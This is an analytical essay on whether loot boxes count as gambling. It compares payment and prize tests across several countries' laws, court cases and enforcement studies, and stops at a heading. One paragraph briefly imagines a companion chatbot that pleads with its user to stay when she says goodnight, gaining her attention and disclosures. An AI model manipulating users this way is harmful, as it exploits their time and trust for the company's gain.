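A wider definition would deal with real evasions, since Blizzard's buyers were paying for boxes and the customers of a sweepstakes casino are mostly paying for Sweeps Coins. It might also protect children, who often have more time than money. Xiao (2021), in *Regulating Loot Boxes as Gambling?*, mentions the hypothesis that free boxes make gambling seem normal to children, but says evidence for it is still missing. Xiao also warns that publishers may move to season passes, which sell the opportunity to earn rewards by collecting points for a limited time. A rule about random draws would miss a pass with fixed rewards, however widely it defined payment.

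The case against counting attention as payment is that nearly everything takes time. If attention were enough, every free game with a random reward would involve a stake, and a radio phone-in would need a gambling licence. The possible harm also differs, because a player who watches advertisements loses time but not money. Suppose an advertisement lasts 30 seconds and earns the publisher two cents. At the 1% odds used earlier, a determined player would watch for 50 minutes on average before winning and earn the publisher $2, instead of spending €200 on boxes.

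Britain's Schedule 2 suggests a workable middle course by defining payment to include buying goods or services at a price that reflects the opportunity to take part. That would cover twelve yuan for a fifth of a spray, because nobody would pay that price without the boxes, but not a McDonald's meal sold at its usual price. The definition includes disguised payments of money but not attention, which is probably right for a law enforced mainly through licences and criminal penalties.

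A definition that requires a money payment would do little about manipulative AI products. A companion chatbot that pleads with its user to stay when she says goodnight may be free, or she may pay the same monthly fee whether she stays or leaves. The company gains more of her attention and whatever she discloses in that time.

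## Prize: what counts as something of value

Many laws treat a paid random draw as gambling only if the player can win something of value. Loot boxes rarely pay out money. A buyer gets a virtual footballer or a costume, which may be worth a great deal to her and nothing to a stranger. Legislators and judges therefore have to choose between the value players attach to an item and the price it would fetch.

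### Any win in Belgium, money's worth in Britain

Under section 6 of Britain's Gambling Act 2005, a prize in gaming means "money or money's worth". An item has money's worth if the player can readily exchange it for cash. FIFA cards don't qualify because EA lets players trade them only for coins they can't use outside the game.

The Act does not limit lottery prizes to money, so some campaigners asked whether loot boxes might be lotteries. Britain's culture department, DCMS, answered in its *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes* (2022) that loot-box buyers would not normally form the "class" of people that the definition of a lottery requires.

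Belgium's Gaming Act requires only "a win of any kind". In *Research Report on Loot Boxes*, a memorandum from the secretariat of the Belgian Gaming Commission, Naessens (2018) interpreted these words as broadly as possible. He counted a skin that only changes how a gun looks as a win if players value it and the developer encourages them to, for instance by colour-coding rare items or offering them for only a few weeks. He also counted any advantage over players who had not bought boxes.

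Naessens went further and argued that a player need not win, because losing a stake is enough. If the item is worth less than the player paid, the difference is her loss. Publishers had argued that their virtual items have no value, but he replied that the player would then lose her whole stake and the publisher would win it.

The reply is clever, but it also covers a lot of ordinary shopping. A child who buys a chocolate egg and finds a toy he already has would have lost a stake, and only the requirement of a "game" would keep the egg outside the Act. Naessens read that requirement broadly too, since he thought pressing a button to spin a wheel could satisfy it.

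He applied the test to four games in April 2018.

| Game | Contents of the box | Win or loss | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwatch | Four cosmetic items | Rarity and limited events gave items value; duplicates were a loss | Paid boxes are gambling |
| Star Wars Battlefront II | Cards that strengthened a character, among other items | Advantage over players without the cards | Gambling before release, but not afterwards |
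| FIFA 18 | Footballers and other team items | Stronger team and higher ranking; useless duplicates were a lost stake | Paid packs are gambling |
| Counter-Strike: Global Offensive | Weapon skins | Market price above or below the cost of box and key | Paid boxes are gambling |

The Belgian definition covered Overwatch even though the game's items gave no advantage in play. Naessens relied on how much people wanted the items, citing estimates that a player would need 1,300 to 1,600 boxes, or about 1,250 hours of play, to collect everything. Battlefront II fell outside the definition because EA had removed paid crates shortly before the launch in November 2017, and Naessens did not treat credits that players could only earn as a stake.

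The difference between the two countries would also matter for some AI products. If a companion app sold random pictures of its character, each picture could be a win in Belgium, but it would not be a prize in Britain unless users could sell it.

### Transferable goods in the Netherlands

The Dutch regulator, the Netherlands Gaming Authority, took a position between these two. Its *Study into loot boxes* (2018) covered ten games that were popular on a video-streaming platform. The regulator found that four of them broke the law because players could transfer what they won. It reasoned that transferable goods have a market value because players can sell them.

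The regulator did not require evidence of actual sales. For three of the four games, players could sell items on outside websites or stake them on roulette and esports matches. The regulator found no such sites for the fourth game but still counted its items as prizes. It also said it did not see large numbers of players using the marketplaces that existed. The study does not name the games, but according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot boxes in leading games violate Dutch gambling legislation*, the Dutch broadcaster NOS identified them as FIFA 18, Dota 2, PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds and Rocket League.

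The Dutch regulator rejected the argument, often made by publishers, that nobody loses because a loot box is never empty. It reasoned that the contents differ in value and that the real winner is the person who gets the expensive item.

The other six games were lawful, although the regulator thought that all ten could be addictive and that the lawful ones conflicted with the Betting and Gaming Act's aim of preventing addiction. Because the Dutch test required a prize, the regulator had to clear games it considered risky. The test also became less important after the Council of State overturned the order against EA in 2022 without deciding whether a digital footballer is a prize.

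DCMS describes two other definitions. In Japan, items from loot boxes are prizes even if they have no value outside the game. A 2022 Spanish proposal would have covered prizes that players can resell or exchange in a "real or fictitious market", which would probably include FIFA's internal transfer market.

### Why Britain kept its definition

The British government asked for evidence on loot boxes in September 2020. It received more than 32,000 responses to a survey of players and parents, and 50 submissions from companies, researchers and others. Some respondents wanted Parliament to change the definition of a prize. They argued that people who pay for loot boxes evidently value the contents, regardless of what anyone else would pay for them, and that this value is enough to make people gamble.

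In July 2022, the UK government decided not to amend the Gambling Act. Its main reason was that players cannot normally cash out their rewards legitimately, and use them mostly to enjoy the game. It also feared that any definition broad enough to cover the many kinds of loot box would also cover football stickers, trading cards and wine-of-the-month clubs, since their buyers do not know exactly what they will receive either. A narrow definition would miss other ways games get players to overspend.

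Other reasons were administrative. Consultants had estimated in 2021 that adding loot boxes to the Gambling Commission's remit would nearly double its annual costs. Gambling duties depend on the difference between stakes and winnings, which is hard to calculate when the winnings are in-game items such as costumes. The government also expected many publishers to redesign their games or stop selling loot boxes in Britain instead of applying for licences, so it might build an expensive system that few companies used.

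The wine-club objection shows that a careless definition would be too broad, but DCMS itself accepted that careful drafting could help single out loot boxes. The objections about tax and licensing are stronger, but they concern the consequences of classifying loot boxes as gambling and would not apply to a separate rule, such as a ban on sales to children. The government chose to ask the industry for better protection first, including blocking children's purchases without a parent's permission.

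### Resale against the publisher's rules

A publisher can forbid players to sell items for money, but some will do it anyway. If a game allows trading between players, one can hand over an item inside the game and receive payment outside it. Players can also sell a whole account by giving the buyer the password. Some websites connect to players' accounts through the game platform's own software interface and arrange item sales.

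Games companies told the British government that such sales break their terms of service, that they take action against the websites, and that the vast majority of items are never traded. None could give exact estimates, so it is hard to say how effective the bans are.

Regulators and courts disagree about whether players' sales of prizes for cash should count against the publisher. The Dutch regulator's 2018 test depended on whether the game allowed transfers, regardless of any ban on selling for cash. The British government took the view that a prize players can readily exchange for cash may be money's worth, and it told companies to be vigilant about third-party sites. As an example of enforcement, it cited the successful prosecution of the people who ran FutGalaxy, a website that took bets in FIFA's virtual currency. EA, FIFA's publisher, was not a defendant in that case.

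It seems reasonable to judge a publisher by what it controls. A court could ask whether the publisher built the transfer system, whether it profits from outside sales, and what it has done to stop them. A test based only on the written terms would let a publisher keep its boxes lawful with a ban on sales that it never enforces, while a test met by any outside sale would make a publisher an illegal gambling operator because strangers are selling passwords.

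### The Austrian refund cases

Austrian courts have examined these questions in detail because FIFA players sued for refunds and lower courts reached conflicting results. The Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof, OGH) has decided that FIFA packs are not gambling. In its first ruling, case 6 Ob 228/24h of 18 December 2025, it upheld the dismissal of a player's claim. The Higher Regional Court of Vienna had allowed the appeal because the Supreme Court had never ruled on loot boxes, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court shifts the playing field* (2026).

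In a second case, a player spent €5,521.93 on FIFA Points in the PlayStation store between April 2014 and December 2020 and used them to buy packs. He sued the store's operator for the full sum, arguing that neither it nor EA's Swiss subsidiary had a gambling licence. The OGH (2026) rejected his final appeal on 28 January.

His lawyers argued that the footballers had real value because players could trade them on the internal market, where rarer ones cost more, or sell a whole account for money. But according to the court record, players could use only coins on the transfer market and could not buy coins for money within the game. The contents also stopped working in the next year's edition. Outsiders did buy and sell coins and accounts for real money, but this broke the terms of use, and EA's subsidiary acted against it.

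Both lower courts rejected the claim, for different reasons. The trial court held that the packs were closely tied to a game whose result did not depend mainly on chance, and that the outside market did not count against the companies because they had done enough to prevent it. The appeal court relied on the contract. Austrian law treats gambling as a contract with an uncertain economic outcome, and under the terms of use the player had bought packs only to use their contents in the football game. In the court's view, a bad pack might be less useful to him in the game, but he ran no economic risk.

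The appeal court gives a lot of weight to terms that the publisher writes and the player accepts with a click. It also describes the player's position oddly, since he had spent more than €5,500 without being able to know what he would get for it. The trial court is more convincing on resale because it relies on what the companies actually did.

The Supreme Court's rule is more about chance than prizes. In its ruling of 10 March, the OGH (2026) summarized the rule by saying that packs and game mode form one whole, in which skill counts. This resembles the Dutch ruling of 2022. In a similar case decided on 20 February, the OGH (2026) described the December judgment as the first to hold that these packs are not gambling.

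Other loot boxes could still be gambling in Austria. GamesMarket's *Austrian Supreme Court*, a trade-press account, notes that the judges tied their assessment to the game in which the box appears. Petschinka and Terharen (2026), in the Austrian law journal *ecolex*, discuss why the ruling may not apply to other loot boxes or to card packs, and when resale should count against the publisher. A box whose contents players mostly sell would be the obvious candidate for a gambling ruling.

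### American courts and things of value

American states define a prize in different words, which is partly why the best-known rulings conflict. In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), a federal appeals court considered Big Fish Casino, an app where people played slot machines and other casino games with virtual chips. Players could not cash in the chips, but under Washington State's law, a "thing of value" includes a credit that extends entertainment or the privilege of playing a game without charge. Players who ran out of chips had to buy more to continue, so the court held that the chips had value. It rejected a separate argument that black-market sales gave the chips value, because the app's terms prohibited those sales.

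*Mason v. Machine Zone* (2017), which involved virtual gold and a casino wheel, reached the opposite result under Maryland's differently worded statute. In *Mai v. Supercell*, a federal trial court in California dismissed a claim over random rewards in the mobile games Clash Royale and Brawl Stars. The player could not turn his rewards into money, and his enjoyment of them did not make them a thing of value under California's gambling law.

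*Kater* would not automatically cover loot boxes, even in Washington, because a costume doesn't buy another turn as a casino chip does. A FIFA card is closer to a chip, since a player can sell it on the transfer market for coins and spend the coins on another pack. A lawyer could argue that the card therefore extends play in the same way. EA could answer that the player can keep playing football without opening more packs.

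### New York's suit against Valve

The prize element is easier for American courts to decide with Valve's loot boxes because players can sell what they win. New York's attorney general sued Valve on 25 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY AG Sues Valve for Promoting Illegal Gambling Via Video Games* (2026), the complaint covers Counter-Strike, Team Fortress and Dota, and alleges that players pay for a chance at rare prizes they can exchange for money.

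New York's definition of "something of value" covers money, property, exchangeable tokens and, in words much like Washington's, credits that extend play. Valve can't easily blame outsiders for resale, since it runs the Steam Community Market and takes a share of each sale. Outside websites pay sellers cash, but sellers on Valve's market receive Steam credit, so part of the dispute may be whether store credit counts as property.

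In May 2026, Valve asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing, according to Insider Gaming, that the attorney general's definition of gambling could also cover baseball cards, Pokémon and Magic cards, Labubu dolls and McDonald's Happy Meals. The comparison with baseball cards is serious, because buyers pay for a random selection and can sell the valuable ones. The 2002 ruling on baseball cards does not help Valve much, because it left open whether the packs were gambling under state law. A court could also distinguish card packs from Valve's loot boxes on the ground that card makers do not usually run the resale market.

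Players in Washington have brought a parallel suit, *Flauto v. Valve*, under a state statute that lets people recover gambling losses. *New York and Washington take on the final boss of loot boxes*, an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that if the players have standing under that statute, a federal court could have to decide whether Valve's boxes are illegal gambling in the state where *Kater* arose.

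### The Brazilian judgment against Blizzard

A Brazilian court focused on the buyers' age and found that loot boxes whose contents have no resale value were gambling for minors. In June 2026, it ordered Activision Blizzard to pay $3.5 million over loot boxes in Overwatch, Hearthstone and Call of Duty. PC Games' *Lootboxen sind Glücksspiel, und deshalb muss Blizzard zahlen* (2026) reports that ANCED, a children's rights organisation, began the civil case in 2021. ANCED argued that the boxes were disguised gambling aimed at children, and pointed to their coloured lights, limited-time events and random rewards.

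The court held the companies liable for selling the boxes to minors. It stressed that the proceedings were civil and that it was not convicting them of a gambling offence, although some headlines called the payment a fine for illegal gambling. The court also ruled against Riot Games, Tencent, Apple and Microsoft, whose total was about $12.6 million. The money goes to a public fund for young people, and minors who can prove a loss can claim compensation. The companies must also show a warning and the odds on the purchase screen, check ages and refund parents whose children bought boxes without permission. They can still appeal.

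Overwatch's cosmetic items would not be prizes in Britain, because players cannot sell them. The Brazilian judgment applies whether or not players can resell the items, so it is harder to avoid by redesigning the prize. But it protects only minors, so adults who spend too much on the same boxes gain little from it beyond disclosure of the odds.

### Resale value and harm

*Paying for Loot Boxes Is Linked to Problem Gambling* (Zendle, Cairns and colleagues, 2020) reports an online survey of 1,200 players about their spending on loot boxes, the features of the boxes they bought and their gambling. People who spent more on loot boxes tended to have more severe gambling problems, whether or not they could cash out the items. This weakens the case for the cash-out test, although being able to cash out may have strengthened the link slightly, as may near misses.

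The survey took place at one point in time and relied on players' own reports of their spending, which people often remember badly. The researchers did not assign players to different kinds of box, so those who chose games with saleable items may have differed from the others to begin with. The result is still a problem for the British definition, which excludes boxes that show much the same link with gambling problems as the ones it covers.

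A review for the British government found 15 studies of loot boxes and problem gambling, all of which supported a link between them. Most measured gambling problems with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. The reason for the link is unclear. Spending on loot boxes might cause gambling problems, or people who already have such problems might be drawn to loot boxes. Impulsive people might also be more likely both to gamble and to buy loot boxes. Two studies tried to separate these explanations. In one, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other gambling, but in the other it remained after they accounted for both gambling and impulsivity.

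DCMS also mentions newer studies. A 2021 analysis of more than 7,000 loot-box buyers, commissioned by the charity GambleAware, found that 5% spent over £70 a month and that about a third of this group were problem gamblers. A 2022 study linked spending to gambling symptoms but not to worse mental wellbeing. *The Gamblers of the Future?* (Brooks and Clark, 2023) followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have taken up gambling by the end. The spending came before the gambling, though a taste for risk could still explain both.

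The government's consultation also included a comparison between loot boxes and physical trading cards, which players can sell freely. An academic respondent had found only one study of gambling problems and trading-card spending, and it showed no link like the one for loot boxes. This is weak evidence, but it again suggests that resale value is a poor guide to harm. The speed of digital purchases may matter more, since a player can buy and open dozens of loot boxes in one sitting.

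The Dutch regulator's 2018 study suggests why saleable boxes might still look worse in some comparisons. The regulator scored each box on features associated with risky gambling. Three of the four boxes with transferable items used near misses, and none of the six others did. If players of those three games had more problems, the cause could be the near misses rather than resale. The regulator had designed its scoring tool for gambling with money and advised caution about the results.

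Austria's gambling-addiction centre, Fachstelle Glücksspielsucht, objects to the Supreme Court's ruling on grounds of harm. Its *Stellungnahme zum OGH-Urteil 6 Ob 228/24h* describes loot boxes as addictive and as a gateway to traditional gambling. The studies don't prove this, because most of them can't show cause. But a legislator does not need proof of cause to act. If people with gambling problems buy the most boxes, sellers make money from people who are struggling, even if something else caused their problems.

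### Making the items untradable

A publisher can take its loot boxes outside a resale-based test by switching off trading. The game still sells the same box with the same odds, but players can no longer transfer what they win, so the contents have no market value. The Dutch regulator's 2018 study treated boxes without transferable goods as lawful, which made this the simplest redesign for the Dutch market.

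Removing trading can leave determined buyers worse off. Respondents told the British government that Dutch players might have to buy more boxes because they could no longer get items by trading. In the earlier example, a €2 box has a 1% chance of holding the wanted item. If the other contents are worthless, someone who opens boxes to sell the contents breaks even on average when the item sells for €200, so in a working market its price should settle near that. A player can then buy the item for about €200 and avoid the risk of a long unlucky run. Without trading, she has to open boxes until she gets the item, with about a 5% chance of spending more than €600.

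Because the redesigned items are untradable, players can't stake them on unlicensed roulette sites or open boxes in the hope of making money. The redesign removes the part of the product that most resembles a casino but keeps the part that makes people overspend on a favourite footballer. To prevent overspending, a legislator would need a different rule, such as a spending limit or a duty to sell each item directly at a fixed price.

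### One FIFA pack under five laws

Suppose a player buys 100 FIFA Points for about a euro and spends them on one pack. The table applies each law's elements to that purchase.

| Law | Chance | Payment | Prize | Gambling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Met: a minor role is enough | Met: bought points are a stake | Met: any win or loss counts | Yes, in the regulator's view |
| Netherlands | Not met: the pack is part of a game of skill | Not required | Met in the regulator's view; the top court left it open | No |
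| Great Britain | Probably met | Not required for gaming | Not met: the cards are not money's worth | No |
| Austria | Not met: skill counts in the game mode as a whole | Disputed | Disputed: an appeal court saw no economic risk | No |
| New York | Met for the pack alone; arguable for the whole game | Probably met | Uncertain: no authorised cash sale, but cards can lead to more packs | Uncertain |

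Small changes to the purchase would alter some of these answers. If the player had paid with coins she earned in matches, the Belgian regulator would not have counted a stake, and the pack would have been lawful there. If EA let players sell their footballers for cash, the cards would become money's worth in Britain, and the answer there would probably change to yes. Cash sales could also change the Dutch and Austrian answers, because more people might open packs just to sell the contents, which would make it harder for EA to argue that the packs are only part of the football game.

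## What enforcement achieved

Belgium's gambling regulator regards FIFA packs sold for money as illegal gambling, and publishers that sell them there have risked prosecution since 2018. *Counterplay* (2023), a study of how Belgian adolescents got around the ban, describes the ban as theoretically the highest protection a state can give players against loot boxes. Four years after the ban began, most of the top-earning iPhone games in Belgium still sold loot boxes.

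### Counting loot boxes on Belgian iPhones

The main evidence comes from Xiao's *Breaking Ban* (2023). Xiao preregistered the study in April 2022. Reviewers approved the hypotheses and method before any data existed, so Xiao could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Xiao then checked whether each of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium sold random rewards for real money, either directly or through a currency that players could buy.

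Xiao found random rewards on sale in 82 of the 100 games, whereas a fully effective ban would have left none. Among games rated suitable for ages 12 and up, 80.2% sold them. Karhulahti (2022), the study's editor, notes in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* that the rate was also significantly higher than the international benchmark Xiao had set.

Britain, which has no ban, offers a rough comparison. *What are the odds?*, a study of odds disclosure, found that 75 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain sold loot boxes of their own in mid-2021. The gap between that figure and Belgium's 82 means little, because the counts come from different years and may have classified some games differently. But if the ban had changed what most publishers did, the Belgian figure should have been far lower than the British one.

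The Belgian figure of 82 games out of 100 depends partly on what counts as a loot box. It includes simulated casino games, which the regulator told Xiao are also gambling under Belgian law, even though they pay out no money. In a separate analysis, Xiao removed the 15 simulated casino games, leaving 85. Even if all 15 were among the 82, 67 of the 100 games sold other kinds of random rewards.

Karhulahti raises a harder case, the mobile game Wild Rift. Players could not buy the energy that opened its boxes, but they could buy a season pass and then earn the energy by playing. Xiao counted this as an indirect sale, while Karhulahti doubts that the game was really selling loot boxes. A few such cases could not explain a figure of 82, but they show that the count depends on how broadly a researcher defines payment.

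Karhulahti also warns against treating the study as proof that the ban failed. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining anyone who doesn't, and helmet use has slowly risen from 35% to 60%. An unenforced rule can change habits over time, and a single count cannot show whether that is happening. However, most publishers stood to lose money by obeying the Belgian rule, while wearing a helmet costs a cyclist almost nothing.

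### Which companies withdrew

Several large companies complied. In July 2018, Valve blocked Belgian and Dutch players from opening Counter-Strike boxes, and the next month Blizzard stopped selling Overwatch boxes in Belgium, according to Verdict, a business news site. EA at first refused to change FIFA, insisting that its packs were not gambling, and the Belgian authorities opened a criminal investigation. EA later withdrew the packs. MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* also names Nintendo and Psyonix, the maker of Rocket League, among the companies that complied. PCGamesN reports that Activision Blizzard did not release Diablo Immortal in Belgium or the Netherlands because of concern over its random rewards.

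These were well-known companies whose games politicians and journalists had been discussing. Belgian players of FIFA and Overwatch probably got real protection as a result. Players of less famous mobile games got much less, and Xiao argues that this can reward the wrong companies, because a game that stays on sale illegally can replace one its publisher has withdrawn. A reviewer of the study pointed out that this argument assumes players switch to the remaining games, when they might stop playing instead.

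Some companies took steps to comply only after the study appeared. *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) lists two that did so within weeks of the first press coverage in August 2022. The mobile game Empires & Puzzles acted on 25 August, and Roblox, a platform on which users build and sell their own games, acted on 13 September. The law had not changed, and the list records no prosecutions in the meantime, so being named in the press may have been enough to make them act.

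### Ways round the block

Publishers who withdrew loot boxes usually did so by location, so the same game sold them in London but not in Brussels. Xiao tried to reach the British versions from Belgium, as a determined player might, and succeeded with several games. Governor of Poker 3 appeared to block Belgian players by their internet address. A virtual private network, which makes a phone appear to be in another country, got around the block. The block also failed temporarily at Brussels Airport without such a network.

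Xiao concludes that the most dedicated players, who are likely to be the biggest spenders and the most vulnerable, could reasonably be expected to get round the block too. A reviewer objected that the test showed only that players could do so, and that the game might have earned its Belgian revenue because the block often failed by itself. Xiao and colleagues, writing about China, cite an estimate that the top 1% of spenders provided 26.3% of loot-box revenue. If those players get round a block, it could stop the other 99% and still leave over a quarter of the revenue in place.

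### The regulator's explanation

Neither the Gaming Commission nor Vincent Van Quickenborne, Belgium's justice minister at the time, disputed the findings. Xiao and Denoo (2023) report in *What did players think about Belgium’s ‘ban’ on loot boxes?* that the Commission attributed the lack of enforcement to a shortage of funding and practical obstacles.

The Commission also came to doubt the ban. In a September 2022 notice, it called a general ban "difficult to enforce" and suggested that allowing some loot boxes under set conditions might protect players better. In December 2024, after a workshop with outside experts, it concluded that a ban on paid random items was not desirable. The shift was partly a return to an earlier idea. In 2018, GamesIndustry.biz reported that the Commission was recommending special permits for games with loot boxes while it prepared to involve the police.

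Loot boxes are only one of the Commission's problems. The betting-industry outlet SBC News (2025) reports that the Commission complained in its 2024 annual report that it lacked the staff and budget to enforce new rules on gambling advertising and bonuses. Chambers' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025) notes that the federal government's 2025 coalition agreement promised to update the Gaming Act for new forms of gambling.

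### Illegal advertisements and the case against Apple

Later research found the same pattern in advertising. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to keep a public archive of the advertisements they carry. *Widespread Illegal Advertising of Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games in Belgium* searched Meta's archive for games that Belgian law treats as unlicensed gambling and found that companies were advertising them widely to Belgian users. Katia Segers, a member of the Flemish Parliament, raised the findings there in March 2025. Because of the archive, a regulator no longer has to install a game to discover that a company is promoting it in Belgium.

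A private lawsuit came closer to making an app store responsible. A player sued Apple's European distribution company, and in January 2025 the Enterprise Court of Antwerp, which handles commercial disputes, accepted that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium. The judgment cited Xiao's study as evidence that Apple's store had not complied. The court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer might have clarified how far an app store is responsible for unlawful loot boxes in the games it sells. The parties soon settled and the reference lapsed, leaving the question open. Paying one claimant was probably cheaper for Apple than risking a ruling that would apply throughout the EU.

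### Published odds in China and South Korea

Disclosure rules require much less of a publisher than a ban does, and more publishers follow them. In China, where sellers have had to publish loot-box odds since 2017, Xiao and colleagues found some disclosure in 87 (95.6%) of the 91 top-earning iPhone games that contained boxes in June 2020. Only five (5.5%) showed the odds automatically on the purchase page. Others put them behind small buttons or on a website that a player would have to look for, which the rules allowed because they did not specify where the odds had to appear.

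Compliance was lower under Apple's worldwide rule. *What are the odds?* reports that 48 of the 75 British iPhone games with loot boxes (64.0%) disclosed any odds in 2021. The comparison with China suggests that a legal duty works better than a platform rule, although Chinese publishers may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with their government.

A published figure can also be too general to help. Many games give the odds for a whole tier of items, not for each item. Suppose a €2 box has a 1% chance of a "legendary" item and there are 20 equally likely legendary items. A player who wants a particular one has a 0.05% chance per box, so she would need 2,000 boxes on average, at a total cost of €4,000. The disclosed 1% is true, but she might read it as an expected cost of €200.

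Published odds can be false, as a case in South Korea showed. In January 2024 the country's Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon, one of its largest game companies, 11.6 billion won (about $9 million) over MapleStory. Players bought "cubes" that randomly rerolled the bonuses on their equipment. The commission found that Nexon had lowered some of the odds without telling players, and had set the chance of some of the most popular combinations to zero. It acted under a consumer-protection law on electronic commerce, so the penalty did not depend on whether buying a cube was gambling.

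South Korea's duty to publish odds took effect two months later, in March 2024. A company that violates it first receives an order to correct the problem, and faces criminal penalties only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 20 million won (roughly $15,000), although prison is also possible. The fine is far smaller than the Nexon penalty, so the consumer law remains the more serious threat to a large company.

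The Nexon case also shows a limit of the compliance studies. A researcher can easily check whether a game displays odds, but would have to open thousands of boxes to check whether they are true. Checking the draw directly requires access to the company's records or software, which usually means a public authority must have the power to demand them.

### The Genshin Impact settlement

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and privacy law, reached a similar result without deciding whether loot boxes are gambling. In January 2025 it announced a $20 million settlement with Cognosphere, which publishes Genshin Impact outside China under the name HoYoverse. The game is free to play and earns money by selling random draws for characters and weapons.

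The FTC alleged that the company had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also alleged unfair and deceptive practices under the FTC Act, because the company had misled players about the odds of winning rare prizes and what the prizes really cost. Players had to buy one virtual currency, exchange it for another, and spend that on draws, which made the price of each draw hard to follow.

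Besides requiring a payment, the terms bar Cognosphere from selling loot boxes to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent. Cognosphere must disclose the odds and the exchange rates between its currencies, and it may not sell boxes for virtual currency unless players can also buy them directly with money. The direct-purchase term deals with the layers of currency that made it hard to show consideration in gambling cases.

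The $20 million penalty is more than twenty times the €800,000 maximum that Belgium's regulator had threatened, and the FTC did not have to prove chance, consideration and prize. But the settlement binds only one company, and another publisher could still dispute the same claims because no court ruled on them. Much of the FTC's leverage came from the children's privacy law, which allows large civil penalties. A publisher that collected no data from young children would have faced a weaker case over the same boxes.

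### British self-regulation

Britain left the problem largely to the industry. On 18 July 2023, a year after the government decided not to change the Gambling Act, the trade body Ukie published 11 principles for loot boxes, which companies had 12 months to put into practice. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, tested the three principles that an outsider could measure. They examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain on 18 January 2024 and again on 18 July 2024, the day the deadline expired. They played each game for an hour and gave their age as 17 whenever a game asked.

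| What the principles ask for | Games with loot boxes that complied |
|---|---|
| A parent's consent before anyone under 18 buys a box | 0% |
| Notice before download that the game sells boxes | 23.5% |
| Odds for every box the researchers found | 8.6% |

The 8.6% is not directly comparable with the 64.0% from 2021, because the earlier study counted any disclosure and the later one required it for all the boxes in a game. The two figures therefore do not show that disclosure collapsed in three years. The zero may also depend on how compliance was tested. The principle asks companies to provide technical controls so that under-18s cannot buy boxes without a parent's "consent or knowledge", and a publisher might reply that the phone's parental controls already do this. Xiao and Lund instead looked for a game that asked for consent when a user said she was 17, and found none.

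In June 2024 Xiao and Lund sent their first results to those responsible for the loot-box rules. This gave Ukie and Apple evidence of which games were breaking the rules, along with a request to remove any that did not improve. Every game that was not complying before the deadline was still not complying months after it. Apple could have removed these games from sale but did not, and Ukie does not have that power.

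Part of Ukie's code restated duties that publishers already had and had mostly ignored. Britain's advertising regulator had said in 2021 that advertisements must disclose loot boxes, and it later ruled in two cases that store pages without this information broke the rules. Apple had required games to publish loot-box odds since at least 2019. The age-rating bodies had introduced a warning label for random items in 2020, but *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) found that it was missing from 71% of popular games with loot boxes on Google's store.

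### The four-point plan of December 2026

The government reached much the same conclusion on 4 December 2026. DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) says that the industry's measures "have not been fully effective". It relies on research that the consultancy PUBLIC carried out with the University of York between September 2024 and April 2025.

The headline figure was that 45% of children had spent money on loot boxes. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,493 pupils aged 11 to 17, 1,127 said they had spent money in the past year on loot boxes, random rewards or premium currency. This would include a child who bought coins and spent them on a costume she chose, so the share who paid for a random draw may be considerably smaller. The schools were also a convenience sample.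 The figure does not show that spending has doubled since the earlier figure of 24% for 11- to 16-year-olds.

The researchers' own inspection of games is stronger evidence. They played 20 popular games for two hours each and found paid boxes in 13, eight of them mobile games. Only two of those eight gave odds for every box, and in five the researchers found no way to request a refund inside the game. The sample is small, but the results agree with what Xiao and Lund found in a larger one.

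Parents were not making up for the gaps in enforcement. Although 83.8% knew they could require approval for purchases, only 21.8% used a technical spending limit, according to *UK Orders Tighter Loot Box Protections For Children* (2026). Most (58.2%) relied on a verbal agreement with the child. A third lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes, so many who gave permission may not have known what they were allowing.

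The new plan has four parts, and Ukie will again lead it:

- **Age assurance.** Parental controls should rest on reliable checks of a player's age, and parents should be able to block games because they contain loot boxes.
- **Awareness.** Ukie will work with PEGI, the European age-rating body, to explain its new ratings and the risks of overspending and gambling.
- **Information.** Parents should find guidance on controls and refunds in one place online.
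- **Monitoring.** Ukie will update its principles and report on progress.

The implementation plan is due in late January 2027, and progress reports will follow six and 12 months later. The government will consider legislation if progress lags (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Loot Box Plan*). Its first planned opportunity to do so is therefore about July 2027, five years after ministers first promised not to hesitate to consider legislation if the industry failed to improve.

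Age ratings have changed more. Since June 2026, PEGI has rated newly submitted games with paid random items 16, and in October the British ratings authority began raising lower ratings on existing digital games to 16. The government's research predates both changes, so it can't show whether they work. A 16 rating does not stop a 13-year-old whose parents let her play, but it applies to the whole game and a publisher can't hide it behind a button. It also gives publishers a reason to remove loot boxes to keep a rating of 3, 7 or 12.

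### The role of the app stores

Apple's store appears in nearly all of these results. Apple wrote a rule on odds, distributed games that broke Belgian law and could have removed the games that ignored the British code. It also keeps between 15% and 30% of each sale, which *What are the odds?* describes as a conflict of interest because the company that enforces the rule earns more if players overspend.

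Apple's and Google's app stores do not reliably identify games that sell loot boxes. In the British research of 2024 and 2025, Apple flagged paid random items in four of the eight mobile games that sold them, and Google flagged six. Both could have done better, since the researchers found loot boxes in all eight by playing each game for two hours.

Instead of tracing 82 publishers, many of them abroad, a regulator could write to one store that already has a contract with all of them and can stop sales in a particular country. Belgium has taken a similar approach to illegal gambling websites, seeking technical measures from Google and Apple, according to Chambers. However, a store that faces fines may remove lawful games to be safe, and rules for the stores would do little about PC and console games, or about Android games that players install from elsewhere.

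### When breaking the rule pays

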